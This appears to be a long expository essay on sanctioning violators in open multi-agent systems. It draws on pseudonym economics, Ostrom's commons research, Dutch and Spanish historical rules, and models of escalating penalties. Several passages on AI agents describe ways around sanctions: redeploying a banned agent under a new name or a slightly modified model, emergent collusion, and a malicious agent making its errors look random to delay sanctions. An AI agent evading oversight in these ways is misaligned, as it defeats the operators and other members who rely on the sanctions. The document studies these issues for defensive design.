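An excluded agent may be able to return under a new identity, which is known as whitewashing. Feldman and Chuang (2005), in *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms*, find that whitewashing makes otherwise stable strategies easier to displace. It affects every penalty attached to an identity. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive compatible mechanisms for norm monitoring in open multi-agent systems*, propose paying for monitoring out of access fees, because an institution may be unable to collect fines if agents can leave and rejoin under another identity.

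An agent expelled from the pool never loses more than it would by starting again under a new name. If it can return in the next round under a name that costs 5 units, it loses at most 1.25 units per overdraft on average and still gains 10. This holds whether the ban lasts 13 rounds or much longer.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, argue that newcomers are worse off when people can easily change names. They model a large population in which players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 unit and mutual defection gives 0. If only one player defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. Everybody can see the history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

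If names were permanent, players could sustain full cooperation by defecting only against those that had misbehaved in the previous round. With free names, a player can defect, change its name and be treated like a real newcomer. A community-wide grim trigger would prevent this, but a single mistake or malicious player would set it off.

The alternative is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Suppose 10% of players leave each round and newcomers replace them. A veteran that cheats gains 1 unit and has a 90% chance of still being there in the next round, so it must lose at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11 units, by starting again as a newcomer. Veterans impose this loss by defecting against newcomers in about 58% of their meetings, while the newcomers cooperate. Each time, the newcomer loses 2 units and the veteran gains 1, so the community loses 1.

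The average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95 per round, or to 0.86 if a quarter of the players leave each round. Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and mistakes occasionally happen, no other equilibrium does substantially better. Starting newcomers on small, low-risk deals is less efficient because it delays their gains without benefiting the veterans.

Dues must be much higher in the pool, where the operator misses three violations in four. To replace the 13-round suspension, every new member would have to wait 13 rounds before drawing. Membership would then be worth only 15 units to an honest newcomer, instead of 60.

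### Fees, deposits and verified identity

An entry fee of 44.4 units, which a violator would have to pay again one round later, deters overdrafts as well as the 13-round wait does. An honest newcomer keeps about 16 units of value, hardly more than with the wait, but the other members can share the fee, whereas nobody benefits from the wait.

Friedman and Resnick point out several problems with fees. Members who expect a share of future fees may stay longer than they otherwise would, and short-term members will not recover what they paid. Differences in wealth are a harder problem. If rich players feel only 1% of the cost of a fee that poor players feel in full, the fee in the model with 10% turnover must be about 111 units to stop the rich from cheating and returning. A lifetime of cooperation is worth only 10 units, so the poor will stay away.

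A refundable deposit costs honest newcomers much less, since they lose only the use of the money while the operator holds it. But somebody has to decide when a member forfeits it. Friedman and Resnick considered this a disadvantage on the internet, where people often distrust central authorities. It matters less on a platform whose operator already decides whom to suspend.

Their preferred remedy is an identity that each person can obtain only once per community and that need not reveal who the person is. They explain the method with an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a pseudonym on a letter, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside with their real name. An intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which the applicant can show to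 others as a certificate. The intermediary knows that the applicant has a pseudonym, but not which one. The same procedure can be done digitally with encryption.

Members can still use ordinary names but have no reason to, because others refuse to cooperate with anyone who does. Newcomers with a certificate no longer need to pay dues. For software, the certificate would have to belong to a person or company, because if each program got its own, an owner could collect any number of them.

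Johnson relies partly on probation, in which every new agent starts with the minimum voting weight and can't review until it has built up a record. This limits each identity, but not an attacker with thousands of them. If the minimum weight were a tenth of a trusted agent's, ten new identities would have as much weight as one trusted agent. Johnson accepts that a patient attacker can wait out the probation, and recommends registration costs for owners and limits on how fast anyone can create identities.

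### Copies, restarts and replacements

A human violator who changes names is still the same person. The owner of an AI agent, meaning the person or company that deployed it, can rename the agent, replace the model behind the name, or run the same model under many names. An operator that wants to exclude a violator must therefore decide whether to exclude the running instance, the model or the owner.

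| Target | How the owner can avoid the ban | Who else the ban affects |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Start another copy | Few others |
| Model | Modify it slightly | Other owners that use the same model |
| Owner | Register through another company | The owner's well-behaved agents |

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* gives the example of a developer that responds to a ban on "Model A" by deploying "Model A.1", whose parameters differ by 1%. No accepted standard exists for how much a model must change before it counts as a new one. A ban on a model also seems too broad when the violation came from one owner's instructions or tools.

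Deterrence requires somebody who can foresee the penalty and change the agent's behaviour. That may be the owner, even if the agent remembers nothing. Suppose one company runs ten agents in the pool, each earning 6 units a round. Suspending only the agent that overdrew requires 13 rounds, as before. If all ten are suspended, the company loses 54 units in the first round alone, more than the 40 needed to deter one overdraft. The penalty must still grow with the number of violations, because all ten agents could overdraw at once for a gain of 100. If each detected overdraft adds one round to the suspension of all ten, the company would lose about 121 units on average by doing this, so it does better by complying.

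Penalising owners may be unfair. As *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* points out, collusion can emerge among agents without anyone having programmed it, and it's often impossible to show which part of a model or its training was responsible. But the owner is usually the only party that can repair the agent or switch it off, so Johnson makes owners responsible for checking their agents' standing and does not accept ignorance of the rules as a defence. At higher levels of the sanction ladder, the protocol notifies the owner, who can pause the agent and fix it.

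In Johnson's protocol, sanctions serve partly as containment because many AI agents are stateless. They keep no memory between interactions, so an agent may not know that it was sanctioned in the previous round. The system must therefore enforce every restriction itself rather than rely on the agent to learn. Sanctions escalate from warnings to limits on how often the agent may act, then to suspended privileges and finally bans. An attentive owner or an agent with a memory may respond to the warnings. For other agents, the later steps limit the damage. Agents and owners can also look up an agent's current status, so an owner could include it in the agent's instructions at the start of each session.

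The protocol handles broken agents separately. If an agent makes errors that look random, such as badly formatted or duplicate submissions, the system quarantines it. Its votes count for less and its contributions go to a low-priority queue, but it does not move up the ladder of sanctions. If nobody repairs it in time, the ordinary sanctions apply. Systematic errors that depend on the quality of the material suggest manipulation and lead to immediate sanctions. A malicious agent might delay sanctions by making its errors look random, though the time limit on quarantine restricts for how long.

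Johnson has proposed these sanctions but not yet shown that they work. Johnson ran 30 simulations of 100 agents at each of two levels of adversity and found that other parts of the protocol improved the quality of accepted material. But the graduated sanctions never triggered, and removing them did not change the results. Johnson still reports that 3.3% of honest and broken agents wrongly received serious sanctions under moderate adversity, and 6.8% under high adversity. Those rates were the same with the sanctions switched off, so they cannot measure how often the protocol would exclude agents by mistake.

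## Graduated sanctions in human commons

Johnson's protocol starts with warnings and ends with bans, although the deterrence calculations gave no reason to punish a second violation more severely than an identical first one. The best-known evidence for graduated penalties comes from villages that shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries.

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) asked how communities kept shared resources productive without an outside authority enforcing the rules from day to day. She compared mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan with irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The specific rules differed from place to place, so she identified eight more general "design principles". According to the fifth, members who break a rule are likely to receive graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context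 of the offence. These sanctions come from other members, from officials who answer to the members, or from both.

Ostrom called her list of principles speculative and did not argue that a commons needs them to survive. She had also chosen the communities because they had lasted, so their success alone cannot show that graduated sanctions helped. Communities that collapsed may have used them too.

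### Small fines in Castellón and Japan

The most detailed figures come from Castellón in eastern Spain, where farmers took turns to draw water from shared canals. Ostrom reports the historian Thomas Glick's analysis of the surviving books of fines for 1443 and 1486. Officials imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. About 42% were for trying to get water illegally, and the rest were for harming people in other ways, such as by flooding a road. The rules authorised high fines, but farmers paid a few pennies at most. The amount varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the farmer's ability to pay.

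Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 chances a year. The books record roughly 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8%. The guards must have missed some, but even if they caught only one theft in four, the rate would be just 3.2%. Two-thirds of the offenders in a given year appear in the book only once, but about 4% appear more than five times, so small fines evidently did not deter everybody.

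Ostrom found that fines in her cases were rarely more than a small fraction of what a violator could gain, so by the earlier calculations they should have deterred almost nobody.

In the Japanese villages Ostrom describes, a fine was only part of the penalty for breaking the rules of the commons. She draws on Margaret McKean's research on three villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, which opened their mountain commons only at set times. Most such villages hired "detectives", who patrolled daily on horseback. A detective who caught an occasional violator could demand cash and sake and keep both. The violator also lost the illegal harvest and had to pay the village to get tools and horses back. The villages' written codes set escalating penalties that depended on the offender's past behaviour. Fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on how serious the offence was and how willing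 the offender was to make amends. The most severe penalties were ostracism and banishment.

Confiscating the harvest removes the gain from every detected violation, and a bad reputation harms families who expect their grandchildren to farm the same land. An operator who copied the low fines without these other losses would have a much weaker system.

Not all commons kept fines low. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 regulation forbade citizens to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed in winter. The fines were substantial, and the official who levied them kept half. In the Philippine irrigation associations, members had to help rebuild a dam that the river destroyed every year. They attended about 94% of their required working days in 1980, and those who stayed away paid fines. Some associations' by-laws also allowed them to suspend or expel members and confiscate their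 land.

### Reasons for a small first penalty

Ostrom explains the low fines with Margaret Levi's idea of "quasi-voluntary compliance", which Levi developed to explain why people pay taxes. Most taxpayers pay even when nobody is forcing them to, although the state can punish those it catches not paying. They keep paying as long as they believe that the government will keep its side of the bargain and that other people are paying too. Similarly, members of a commons follow the rules, except in a dire emergency, if the rules benefit the group and most other members follow them.

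Penalties have to reassure members who comply as well as deter violations, and reassurance depends more on detection than on severity. A farmer caught stealing water learns that others who try it are also likely to be caught, and so has more reason to trust them. The farmer can learn this as well from a fine of a few pennies as from a large one. Members who keep watch also learn how many of the others comply, which gives them a private reason to keep watching.

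A small penalty also makes allowance for hardship. A Castellón farmer whose crop was dying could lose far more than usual by waiting for the next legal turn to irrigate. Ostrom argues that a light fine in such a case is enough to remind someone who normally follows the rules, and that a heavy one may cause resentment and make the person less willing to comply later. The person imposing the penalty may also need leniency one day. In Hirano, a detective once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official opening day. They needed the poles to save their vegetables and thought the village headman had chosen the date badly. Their fine was a donation to the village school.

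If repeat offenders go unpunished, others may stop complying too, so Ostrom expects the penalty to rise when the same person keeps breaking the rules. Her argument gives a reason for graduated penalties that the deterrence model lacked. A fifth violation is much stronger evidence than a first that someone will keep cheating.

This arrangement is far more forgiving than grim trigger. Castellón had 200 recorded thefts a year, or about eight in every two-week rotation, so grim trigger would have ended cooperation there almost immediately. Ostrom knew of no real commons that used grim trigger.

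How much a community can forgive depends on the harm that violations do. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in one Japanese village secretly cut wood against the rules. Inspectors kept quiet because they sympathised and believed the problem was temporary. In the village of Shiwa, by contrast, a single broken dike during a drought could have done so much damage that all the men patrolled together every night.

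Ostrom inferred these reasons from descriptions of whole communities and did not test whether a small first fine produced more compliance than a large one. Some of the reasons apply poorly to software. A program that maximises its payoff cannot resent a fine, and the operator of an open system usually knows much less about an agent's circumstances than a villager knows about a neighbour's. Reassurance applies better, because it matters to any agent whose best choice depends on what others do.

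### Record, seriousness and circumstance

*Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes graduated sanctions, which rise with the number or seriousness of violations, from differentiated sanctions, which depend on the offender's status or the circumstances of the offence. For example, under a differentiated sanction, a first offender who trespasses at night may pay a higher fine than one who trespasses at noon.

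De Moor and colleagues studied the written rules of historical commons, and three of their Dutch examples set penalties by record:

| Rule | First offence | Second offence | Third offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exel, 1621: keeping too many sheep | 6 stuivers per extra sheep | 12 stuivers per extra sheep | Not specified |
| Coevorden, 1617: grazing unbranded animals | 1 daalder | 1 daalder | Loss of the animals |
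| Raalterwoold, 1806: collecting manure | 2 gulden | 6 gulden | 12 gulden |

At Exel, the fine depended on how many sheep a member had over the limit and how often the member had offended before. Officials counted everyone's sheep on Saint Lambert's Day or the usual date. A member with one extra sheep owed 6 stuivers the first time and 12 the second, while a member with five extra owed 30 and then 60. If there was only one count a year, a persistent offender would not have faced the penalty for a third offense until the third year.

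De Moor and colleagues translate the third penalty at Exel as "a price" still to be determined. The Dutch word, *prijs*, could also mean something seized, so perhaps the owner lost the extra sheep, as at Coevorden. Owners at Coevorden paid the second fine if they still had not branded their animals eight days after a new warning. At Raalterwoold, the fine reached 12 gulden at the third offence and stayed the same for every later one.

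Under the same Raalterwoold rule, owners of impounded sheep or pigs paid according to the size of the herd: 2 gulden for up to 25 animals, 3 for up to 60, and 5 gulden and 5 stuivers for more. The fine rose with the seriousness of the offence, but not steeply. An owner already planning to trespass with 25 animals could bring another 35 for one extra gulden. By Stigler's argument for marginal deterrence, the difference should probably have been larger.

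An earlier rule, from Raalterwoold in 1704, varied the fine by status. Anybody who grazed sheep or cut sods inside certain boundary markers owed 2 goudgulden, but a sworn official who failed to report the offence owed four times as much.

The operator of the pool needs different information for each approach. To graduate penalties by seriousness, the operator only has to measure the overdraft. Graduating them by record requires identities that agents cannot easily discard, since an agent that returned under a new identity would start again at the lowest penalty. Differentiation requires reliable information about the agent or its situation, much of which may have to come from the agent itself.

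### Written rules from three countries

De Moor and colleagues then studied how often commoners wrote such penalties into their rules. They selected 24 commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, each of which was supposed to have lasted at least 180 years and to have recorded new or renewed rules in at least three different years. They coded each decision about a rule by whether it carried a sanction and what kind.

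| | Netherlands | Spain | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons studied | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Average lifespan in years | 331.9 | 241.7 | 153.6 |
| Share of rules with a sanction | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Share of graduated sanctions | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Share of differentiated sanctions | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

More than half the Dutch and Spanish rules had no sanction, and graduated sanctions were rare even in the Netherlands. Graduated sanctions were concentrated in certain places and subjects. Coevorden used them most, with 99. A quarter of these dealt with unbranded horses, badly buried animals, or neglected fences and ditches, all of which were dangers to crops and livestock.

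De Moor and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions did not play an important role. They think self-government made many sanctions unnecessary. Dutch commoners usually met every year to decide their own rules, and Spanish users took part in the village council that regulated the commons. In England, manorial courts made the rules, and commoners served on the juries but had less control. The share of English rules with a sanction rose over time until almost every new rule had one, while the Dutch share fell.

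Even the self-governing Dutch commons were more likely to attach sanctions to rules where damage was hard to reverse. The odds that a Dutch rule carried a sanction were about 2.4 times as high if it concerned subsoil resources, which do not renew themselves. De Moor and colleagues found no such association in England.

The historical evidence is weaker than the long time span suggests. The English commons lasted 153.6 years on average, so either some of them did not meet the criterion of lasting at least 180 years or the table uses a different definition of lifespan. A common's recorded lifespan may also depend on how long its documents survived.

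Like Ostrom's sample, this one leaves out commons that failed early, so nobody can tell from it whether graduated sanctions made a commons more likely to last. On average, the Dutch commons had the most graduated sanctions and lasted the longest, but that doesn't settle the question because the three countries also differed in their laws, landscapes and forms of government.

Written rules can also differ from practice. Castellón's written rules set high fines, and the low, flexible fines that Ostrom describes appear only in the books that recorded individual cases. De Moor and colleagues could study only formal sanctions, since informal ones left no trace in the archives. A Dutch rule with no written sanction may have been backed by a neighbour's informal reprimand or the loss of reputation.

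Part of the disagreement is about definitions. De Moor and colleagues first define graduation by the number or severity of offences, but their conclusion refers only to the number. Ostrom's principle refers to the seriousness and context of an offence. A fine that is higher at night depends on context, so it fits her principle reasonably well, but the table classes it as differentiated. The 0.27 for Spain is therefore partly evidence for her principle, but not for penalties that increase with past violations.

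The size of the shares is also uncertain, because De Moor and colleagues do not say whether 0.07 is a share of all rules or only of those with a sanction. If it is a share of all rules, about one in six Dutch sanctions was graduated, which is less negligible than 0.07 suggests.

### Experiments and reviews

Researchers can change the type of sanction in a laboratory while keeping the resource and the other rules the same. In van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, participants shared a resource in a game and could sanction one another. The researchers compared strict sanctioning with graduated sanctioning, in which the severity of the punishment depended on how much the violator had defected before. They also varied whether participants chose the type of sanction or had it imposed on them.

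In the experiment, graduated sanctions supported cooperation better than strict ones in the long term. A long-term advantage makes sense, because a penalty based on past behaviour can distinguish occasional from persistent violators only after their records differ. The result directly supports graduation by record, the form that De Moor and colleagues rarely found. But the long term of an experiment is very short compared with the life of a commons, and an operator cannot determine from this result how steeply penalties should rise.

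Van Klingeren and Buskens found only partial support for the idea that sanctions work better when participants choose them. In *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, DeCaro, Janssen and Lee report a clearer effect from an experiment with 40 groups that shared a resource. Some groups voted on their conservation rules, while others had rules imposed on them. Only some groups could enforce their rules with economic sanctions. Cooperation was strongest in groups that could both vote and enforce, and these groups kept cooperating after the researchers removed enforcement. Cooperation was weakest in groups that could enforce rules imposed on them.

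That experiment fits the contrast between the Dutch and English commons, although it did not compare graduated penalties with fixed ones. It also suggests that part of the success of Ostrom's communities may have come from members' control over the rules (her third principle) rather than from their graduated penalties.

The effects of individual principles are also hard to separate in reviews of many field cases. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) analysed 91 studies that evaluated the eight principles. They concluded that the evidence supports the principles well, though they also proposed a reformulation. Support for the list as a whole is weaker evidence for the fifth principle, graduated sanctions, because a community with clear boundaries, good monitoring and a voice for its members might do well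 under a flat fine. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) address this problem in *Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons* by examining 69 cases of irrigation, fishing and forestry to find out which combinations of principles are associated with success.

The studies conflict over how important graduated sanctions are, but much less over whether they can help. Van Klingeren and Buskens's participants cooperated better under them, while the commons De Moor and colleagues studied often lasted for centuries with few graduated sanctions in their written rules. Both results are possible if graduated sanctions are useful but a commons can manage without them, which is compatible with Ostrom's cautious claim. The experiment is the most relevant evidence for an operator choosing between graduated and fixed penalties, because it is the only one of these studies that compared the two directly.

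## Escalating penalties in models and simulations

Laboratory evidence favours graduated penalties, but the deterrence calculation seems to rule them out. In the pool, an agent gains 10 units from an overdraft and the operator detects one in four, so a penalty of 40 deters a calculating agent. Suppose the operator instead sets the penalty at 20 for the first detected overdraft and 40 for each later one. For an agent with a clean record, the average penalty per overdraft is then only 5 units, less than the 10 it gains, so it overdraws until the operator catches it. This takes four overdrafts on average, which a penalty of 40 from the start would have deterred.

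Most legal systems punish repeat offenders more severely, which economists find puzzling. *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties* (Miceli, 2012) reviews their attempts to explain it. In Becker's approach, the right penalty depends on the harm an act does, so a repeat offence deserves no higher penalty than a first offence that does the same harm. In most models that extend this approach to several periods, the best penalties stay the same or fall.

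*A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders* (Emons, 2001) models people who can offend once in each of two periods and whose total fines cannot exceed their wealth. Suppose an agent in the pool owns 100 units. The table shows how often the operator must detect overdrafts to deter the agent under three ways of dividing the 100 units between the two penalties.

| First penalty | Second penalty | Detection probability needed |
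|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 11% |
| 50 | 50 | 20% |
| 25 | 75 | 40% |

An agent pays the second penalty only if the operator catches it twice, so a unit of wealth deters more as part of the first penalty. The best scheme therefore takes all of the agent's wealth at the first detection and sets no penalty for the second. The missing second penalty hardly matters, because an agent deterred by the first never overdraws at all.

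Emons assumes that every offence is deliberate, that everyone gains the same amount, and that the government can afford to deter everybody. The main arguments for escalation drop one or more of these assumptions.

### Agents that break the rule by accident

In a simple example, a well-meaning agent overdraws by mistake in 5% of rounds, and a faulty one overdraws in every round. The operator detects a quarter of overdrafts and never penalises an agent that complied. It can expel an agent at its first detected overdraft or at its third.

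| | Expelled at first detection | Expelled at third detection |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the well-meaning agent is out within 40 rounds | 40% | 1.4% |
| Chance that the constant violator is out within 40 rounds | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Average overdrafts by the constant violator | 4 | 12 |

Waiting for the third detection keeps nearly all the well-meaning agents and still removes nearly all the constant violators, but it allows eight more overdrafts per constant violator. If each overdraft does 15 units of harm to the other members, that adds 120 units of harm. The stricter rule deprives the average well-meaning agent of about eight rounds. At 6 units a round, minus the harm its slips would have done, that is a loss of about 43 units. The gentler rule is therefore better if there are about three or more well-meaning agents for every constant violator.

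Economists have made similar arguments about accidents. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1979 that a government can overlook a reasonable number of offences and still deter deliberate ones, if people expect to interact with it indefinitely. Emons also describes a model in which courts sometimes convict the innocent. Its creators, Cyrus Chu and colleagues, recommend a slightly higher penalty for repeat offenders. Because courts rarely convict the same innocent person twice, shifting part of the penalty to the second conviction spares innocent people some punishment without weakening deterrence.

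Accidents do not always justify escalation, however. *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders* (Emons, 2007) adds accidents to the model with limited wealth and finds that penalties should still fall for repeat offences if the gain from an offence is small, but rise if it is large. When the gain is large, rising penalties work by making honesty more attractive, without making crime less so, because an honest agent is rarely penalised twice. For example, the operator has about a 0.016% chance of catching the well-meaning agent in two given consecutive rounds, so a heavy second penalty barely raises that agent's expected punishment.

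If expulsion is the only penalty under the three-detection rule, a calculating agent can overdraw until its second detection, eight times on average, and then comply for as long as it stays. The operator can prevent this by also fining agents 40 units at every detection. The calculating agent then never overdraws, the well-meaning agent pays an average of half a unit per round, and the constant violator is still expelled after about 12 overdrafts. Penalties can therefore escalate from a fine that already deters calculating agents to expulsion, which stops agents that do not calculate.

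### What a record reveals

An operator can also use a record of violations to infer what kind of agent it is dealing with. In a 1991 model by Mitchell Polinsky and Daniel Rubinfeld, the government cannot observe each person's illegal gain, but a repeat offence suggests that the gain is high. Emons reports that heavier penalties for repeat offenders can be best in this model, but only for certain parameter values.

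Miceli offers a simpler argument. If punishment is costly and some agents ignore every feasible penalty, a high first penalty wastes money on agents it cannot deter. The enforcer might do better to start with no penalty and raise it for those who offend. In a simplified version of his two-round model, some agents gain 10 from a violation, and no feasible penalty deters the others. Each violation does 15 units of harm, the enforcer detects every violation, and imposing a penalty costs half its size. The table shows the average cost per agent over both rounds.

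| Penalties | Half the agents undeterrable | 80% undeterrable |
|---|---|---|
| None, then none | 30 | 30 |
| None, then 10 | 25 | 31 |
| 20, then none | 20 | 32 |

The high first penalty has to be 20 because it must outweigh the gains from both rounds. When 80% of agents are undeterrable, escalation costs less than the high first penalty, but punishing nobody costs even less. Miceli excludes that last option as uninteresting and concludes that escalation is best when many agents are undeterrable. However, the cost of escalation always lies exactly halfway between the costs of the other two options, so it can never be the lowest. The same is true of every escalating scheme in his full model. Uncertainty about agents' gains is therefore not enough to justify escalation in this model, though it might be if the enforcer could expel undeterrable agents, which the model does not allow.

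Miceli himself thinks that purely economic models miss an important reason why escalating penalties are so common, which is that people find them fair.

Punishing repeat offenders more severely can deter agents from a first offence. Shavell and Polinsky (1996), in *Repeat Offenders and the Theory of Deterrence*, point out that a first conviction then raises the penalty for any later one. van der Made (2019), in *Graduated Punishments in Public Good Games*, finds the same effect in a repeated game where a planner monitors agents imperfectly and does not know their cost of contributing. Graduated punishment can also lead bad types to reveal themselves, though not necessarily if the agents have a finite horizon.

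The effect on future penalties matters only to an agent that expects to violate again. Suppose an agent in the pool has an emergency in 10% of rounds, when an overdraft is worth 50 units instead of 10. The operator charges 30 for the first detected overdraft and 100 for each later one. In an emergency the agent overdraws whatever its record, but a record raises the expected fine by 17.5 units. With a discount factor of 0.9, a first detection therefore adds future fines worth about 13 units to the 30 the agent pays now. The total of 43 is enough to stop it from overdrawing in ordinary rounds. A farmer in Castellón might similarly want to keep the guards' goodwill for a drought.

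Violators may also learn from experience how to evade detection, and *Repeat Offenders* (Mungan, 2010) studies penalties for people who do. If an agent's first overdrafts teach it to tamper with its meter, and its detection probability falls from 0.25 to 0.2, the penalty needed to deter it rises from 40 to 50. But the operator can also learn who the violators are and watch them more closely. If it catches half their overdrafts, a penalty of 20 is enough for them, half what a first offender needs. Learning can therefore justify rising or falling penalties, depending on which side learns faster.

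Shimshack and Ward (2019) argue that when sanctions are costly, it isn't clear whether a regulator that wants as few violations as possible should punish an additional violation more harshly if it comes from a frequent violator. The answer depends partly on how frequent and infrequent violators respond to enforcement. If the frequent violators in the pool are broken programs that don't respond to fines, fining the others more will prevent more overdrafts.

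### When the operator cannot raise the penalty

Regulators often cannot set a penalty high enough to deter. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) lists legal limits, political resistance to severe but rare penalties, and the violator's wealth as obstacles. It also cites evidence that large American companies moved their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets. The owner of a software agent could do the same by running it through a company that owns almost nothing.

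In 1988 Winston Harrington showed that a regulator can get around such a limit by making both inspections and fines depend on a firm's record. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested his model with 114 students. Each student played a firm and chose in every round whether to comply.

| | Good group | Bad group |
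|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Result of an inspection | A violator moves to the bad group | A firm that complied may return to the good group |

Suppose compliance costs 200 per round. The average fine for a violation in the bad group is 150, so a firm that considered one round at a time would violate. But if it complies and passes an inspection, it has a 90% chance of returning to the good group, where it can violate cheaply. With a discount factor of 0.9, violating forever in the bad group costs 1,500 in total, while complying there and violating after each return costs about 877. In Harrington's model, firms therefore comply in the bad group even though compliance costs more than the average fine, an effect economists call enforcement leverage.

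Oddly, the firms that cheat under this scheme are the ones with good records. A firm with these costs spends about 69% of its time in the good group and violates the whole time it is there. The scheme is still better than treating all firms alike. It inspects 29% of the time on average. If the regulator inspected every firm at that rate and always charged the maximum of 300, the average fine would be 88, and no firm with these costs would ever comply.

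The students responded in the predicted direction but much less sharply. With a compliance cost of 200 and a 90% chance of return, they violated in 89% of rounds in the good group and 37% in the bad group, where the model predicts no violations. With a 10% chance of return, the model predicts that everyone in the bad group violates, but the violation rate there rose only to 49%. Cason and Gangadharan attribute this to bounded rationality, meaning that people choose the more profitable option more often, but not always. A designer who sets penalties just above the threshold should therefore not expect violations to stop.

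### Penalties that rise with the harm

In several models called "graduated", the penalty depends on the seriousness of the violation and not on the agent's record. Iwasa and Lee (2013) show in *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous* that fines which grow with the offence can maximise a group's total payoff. Their model is static and leaves out the cost of punishing.

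The pool example shows why differences between agents matter. Suppose an agent can overdraw up to 10 units of water, and each unit harms the others by 1.5. An ordinary agent gains 1 from each unit, while an agent with a failing crop gains 3 from each of the first four and 1 from each of the rest. A flat fine of 40 costs a violator 10 on average. It deters the ordinary agent, but the needy one still overdraws and takes all 10 units, because the last six add nothing to its fine. Its gain of 18 exceeds the harm by only 3. A fine of 6 per unit costs a violator 1.5 per unit on average. This also deters the ordinary agent, but the needy one stops at four units, and its gain of 12 exceeds the harm by 6. If all agents were ordinary, the two fines would work equally well.

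*Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) simulates 2,500 agents that play a public goods game in groups of four and punish one another based on how little each contributed. Each agent has a contribution level, a threshold below which it punishes others, and a punishment severity. Under strict punishment, anyone below the threshold suffers the full penalty and anyone above it suffers none. Under graduated punishment, the penalty falls smoothly as the contribution rises. Agents with low scores are more likely to die, and they are replaced by the offspring of other agents, with small mutations.

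After a million generations, strict punishment produced more cooperation when agents always played with the same neighbours on a grid, while graduated punishment produced more when they played with random partners. Shimao and Nakamaru explain that a neighbour who faces a strict threshold soon has to contribute more than the threshold, and the thresholds then rise too. With random partners, a strict punisher often loses the full amount it takes to punish an agent it will never meet again, whereas a graduated punisher loses less when it punishes those who nearly complied. A penalty that was the same for every level of contribution produced almost no cooperation in either case.

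An open platform, where agents mostly deal with strangers, looks more like the random version. But the result applies to agents that punish one another at a loss to themselves. On the grid, an agent can benefit from harming its neighbours because its offspring may take their places. A platform's operator does not compete for places with the agents it fines.

*Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* (Couto, Pacheco and Santos, 2020) models a fine that depends on how many group members fail to contribute. Groups of four need at least three contributors to avoid the risk of losing everything they have left. Some contributors also pay a tax to support an institution that fines free-riders. Under the graduated scheme, a lone free-rider pays roughly half as much as it would if others free-rode too. The group can still reach its target with one free-rider but not with two, so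 the higher fine applies when free-riding puts the group at risk.

In the model, agents tend to copy strategies that earn more. When the risk of loss was low, graduating both the fine and the tax more than tripled the share of groups that reached the target, compared with keeping both fixed. Graduating only the fine increased cooperation but hardly increased the number of agents that paid for the institution. More agents paid when the tax also fell in groups with few free-riders, because supporting the institution then cost them little.

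This scheme resembles Ethereum's correlation penalty and has the same drawback, that an agent's fine depends on what others do. Couto and colleagues' result, like those of Iwasa and Lee and of Shimao and Nakamaru, does not bear on whether an agent's fifth violation should bring a larger penalty than its first. Shimao and Nakamaru explicitly leave repeat offenders to future work.

### Ostrom's principles as executable rules

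Computer scientists have tried to build Ostrom's institutions directly. *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, by Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, translates six of her eight principles into the Event Calculus, a logical language whose rules state which events make a fact true or false, and under what conditions. For the pool, a designer might write a rule that an agent at sanction level 1 moves to level 2 when an inspector reports that it has overdrawn, and stays there until another event changes its level. A program can then work out every agent's level at any moment from the log of events.

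The rules distinguish between what an agent can physically do, what it is permitted to do, and what it has the institutional power to do. An agent may be able to take more than its allocation without being permitted to. Any agent can send a message that another is suspended, but the message has an effect only if the sender holds the role that carries this power. Members can also change some rules while the system runs, so they could vote to make penalties increase more sharply at each step.

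Pitt and colleagues tested the rules in simulations of agents that share a resource. In each period, agents may contribute to a common pool, request a share, receive an allocation and take what they want, which can be more than they were allocated. Ostrom's principles helped the institutions last longer and keep their members. The researchers also examined how to balance the effort of running these rules against how members behave, since monitoring is wasteful in a group that rarely breaks the rules.

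They conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind. Sufficiency is plausible for agents like the simulated ones, but necessity is surely too strong as a general claim, because De Moor and colleagues rarely found graduated sanctions in long-lived commons.

### Graduated exclusion in a survival game

*Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions*, by Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues, compares graduated sanctions with two alternatives in a simulated group that needs the help even of members who break its rules. Ninety agents, a third of them selfish, must fight an enemy on each of 60 levels, and the enemy becomes about three times as strong by the end. An agent can attack, defend or cower, and cowering lets it recover while the others take the risk. After each victory the group shares out swords, shields and potions. The agents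 agree on who must fight and elect a chair, who can deny violators a share of these items for a number of levels.

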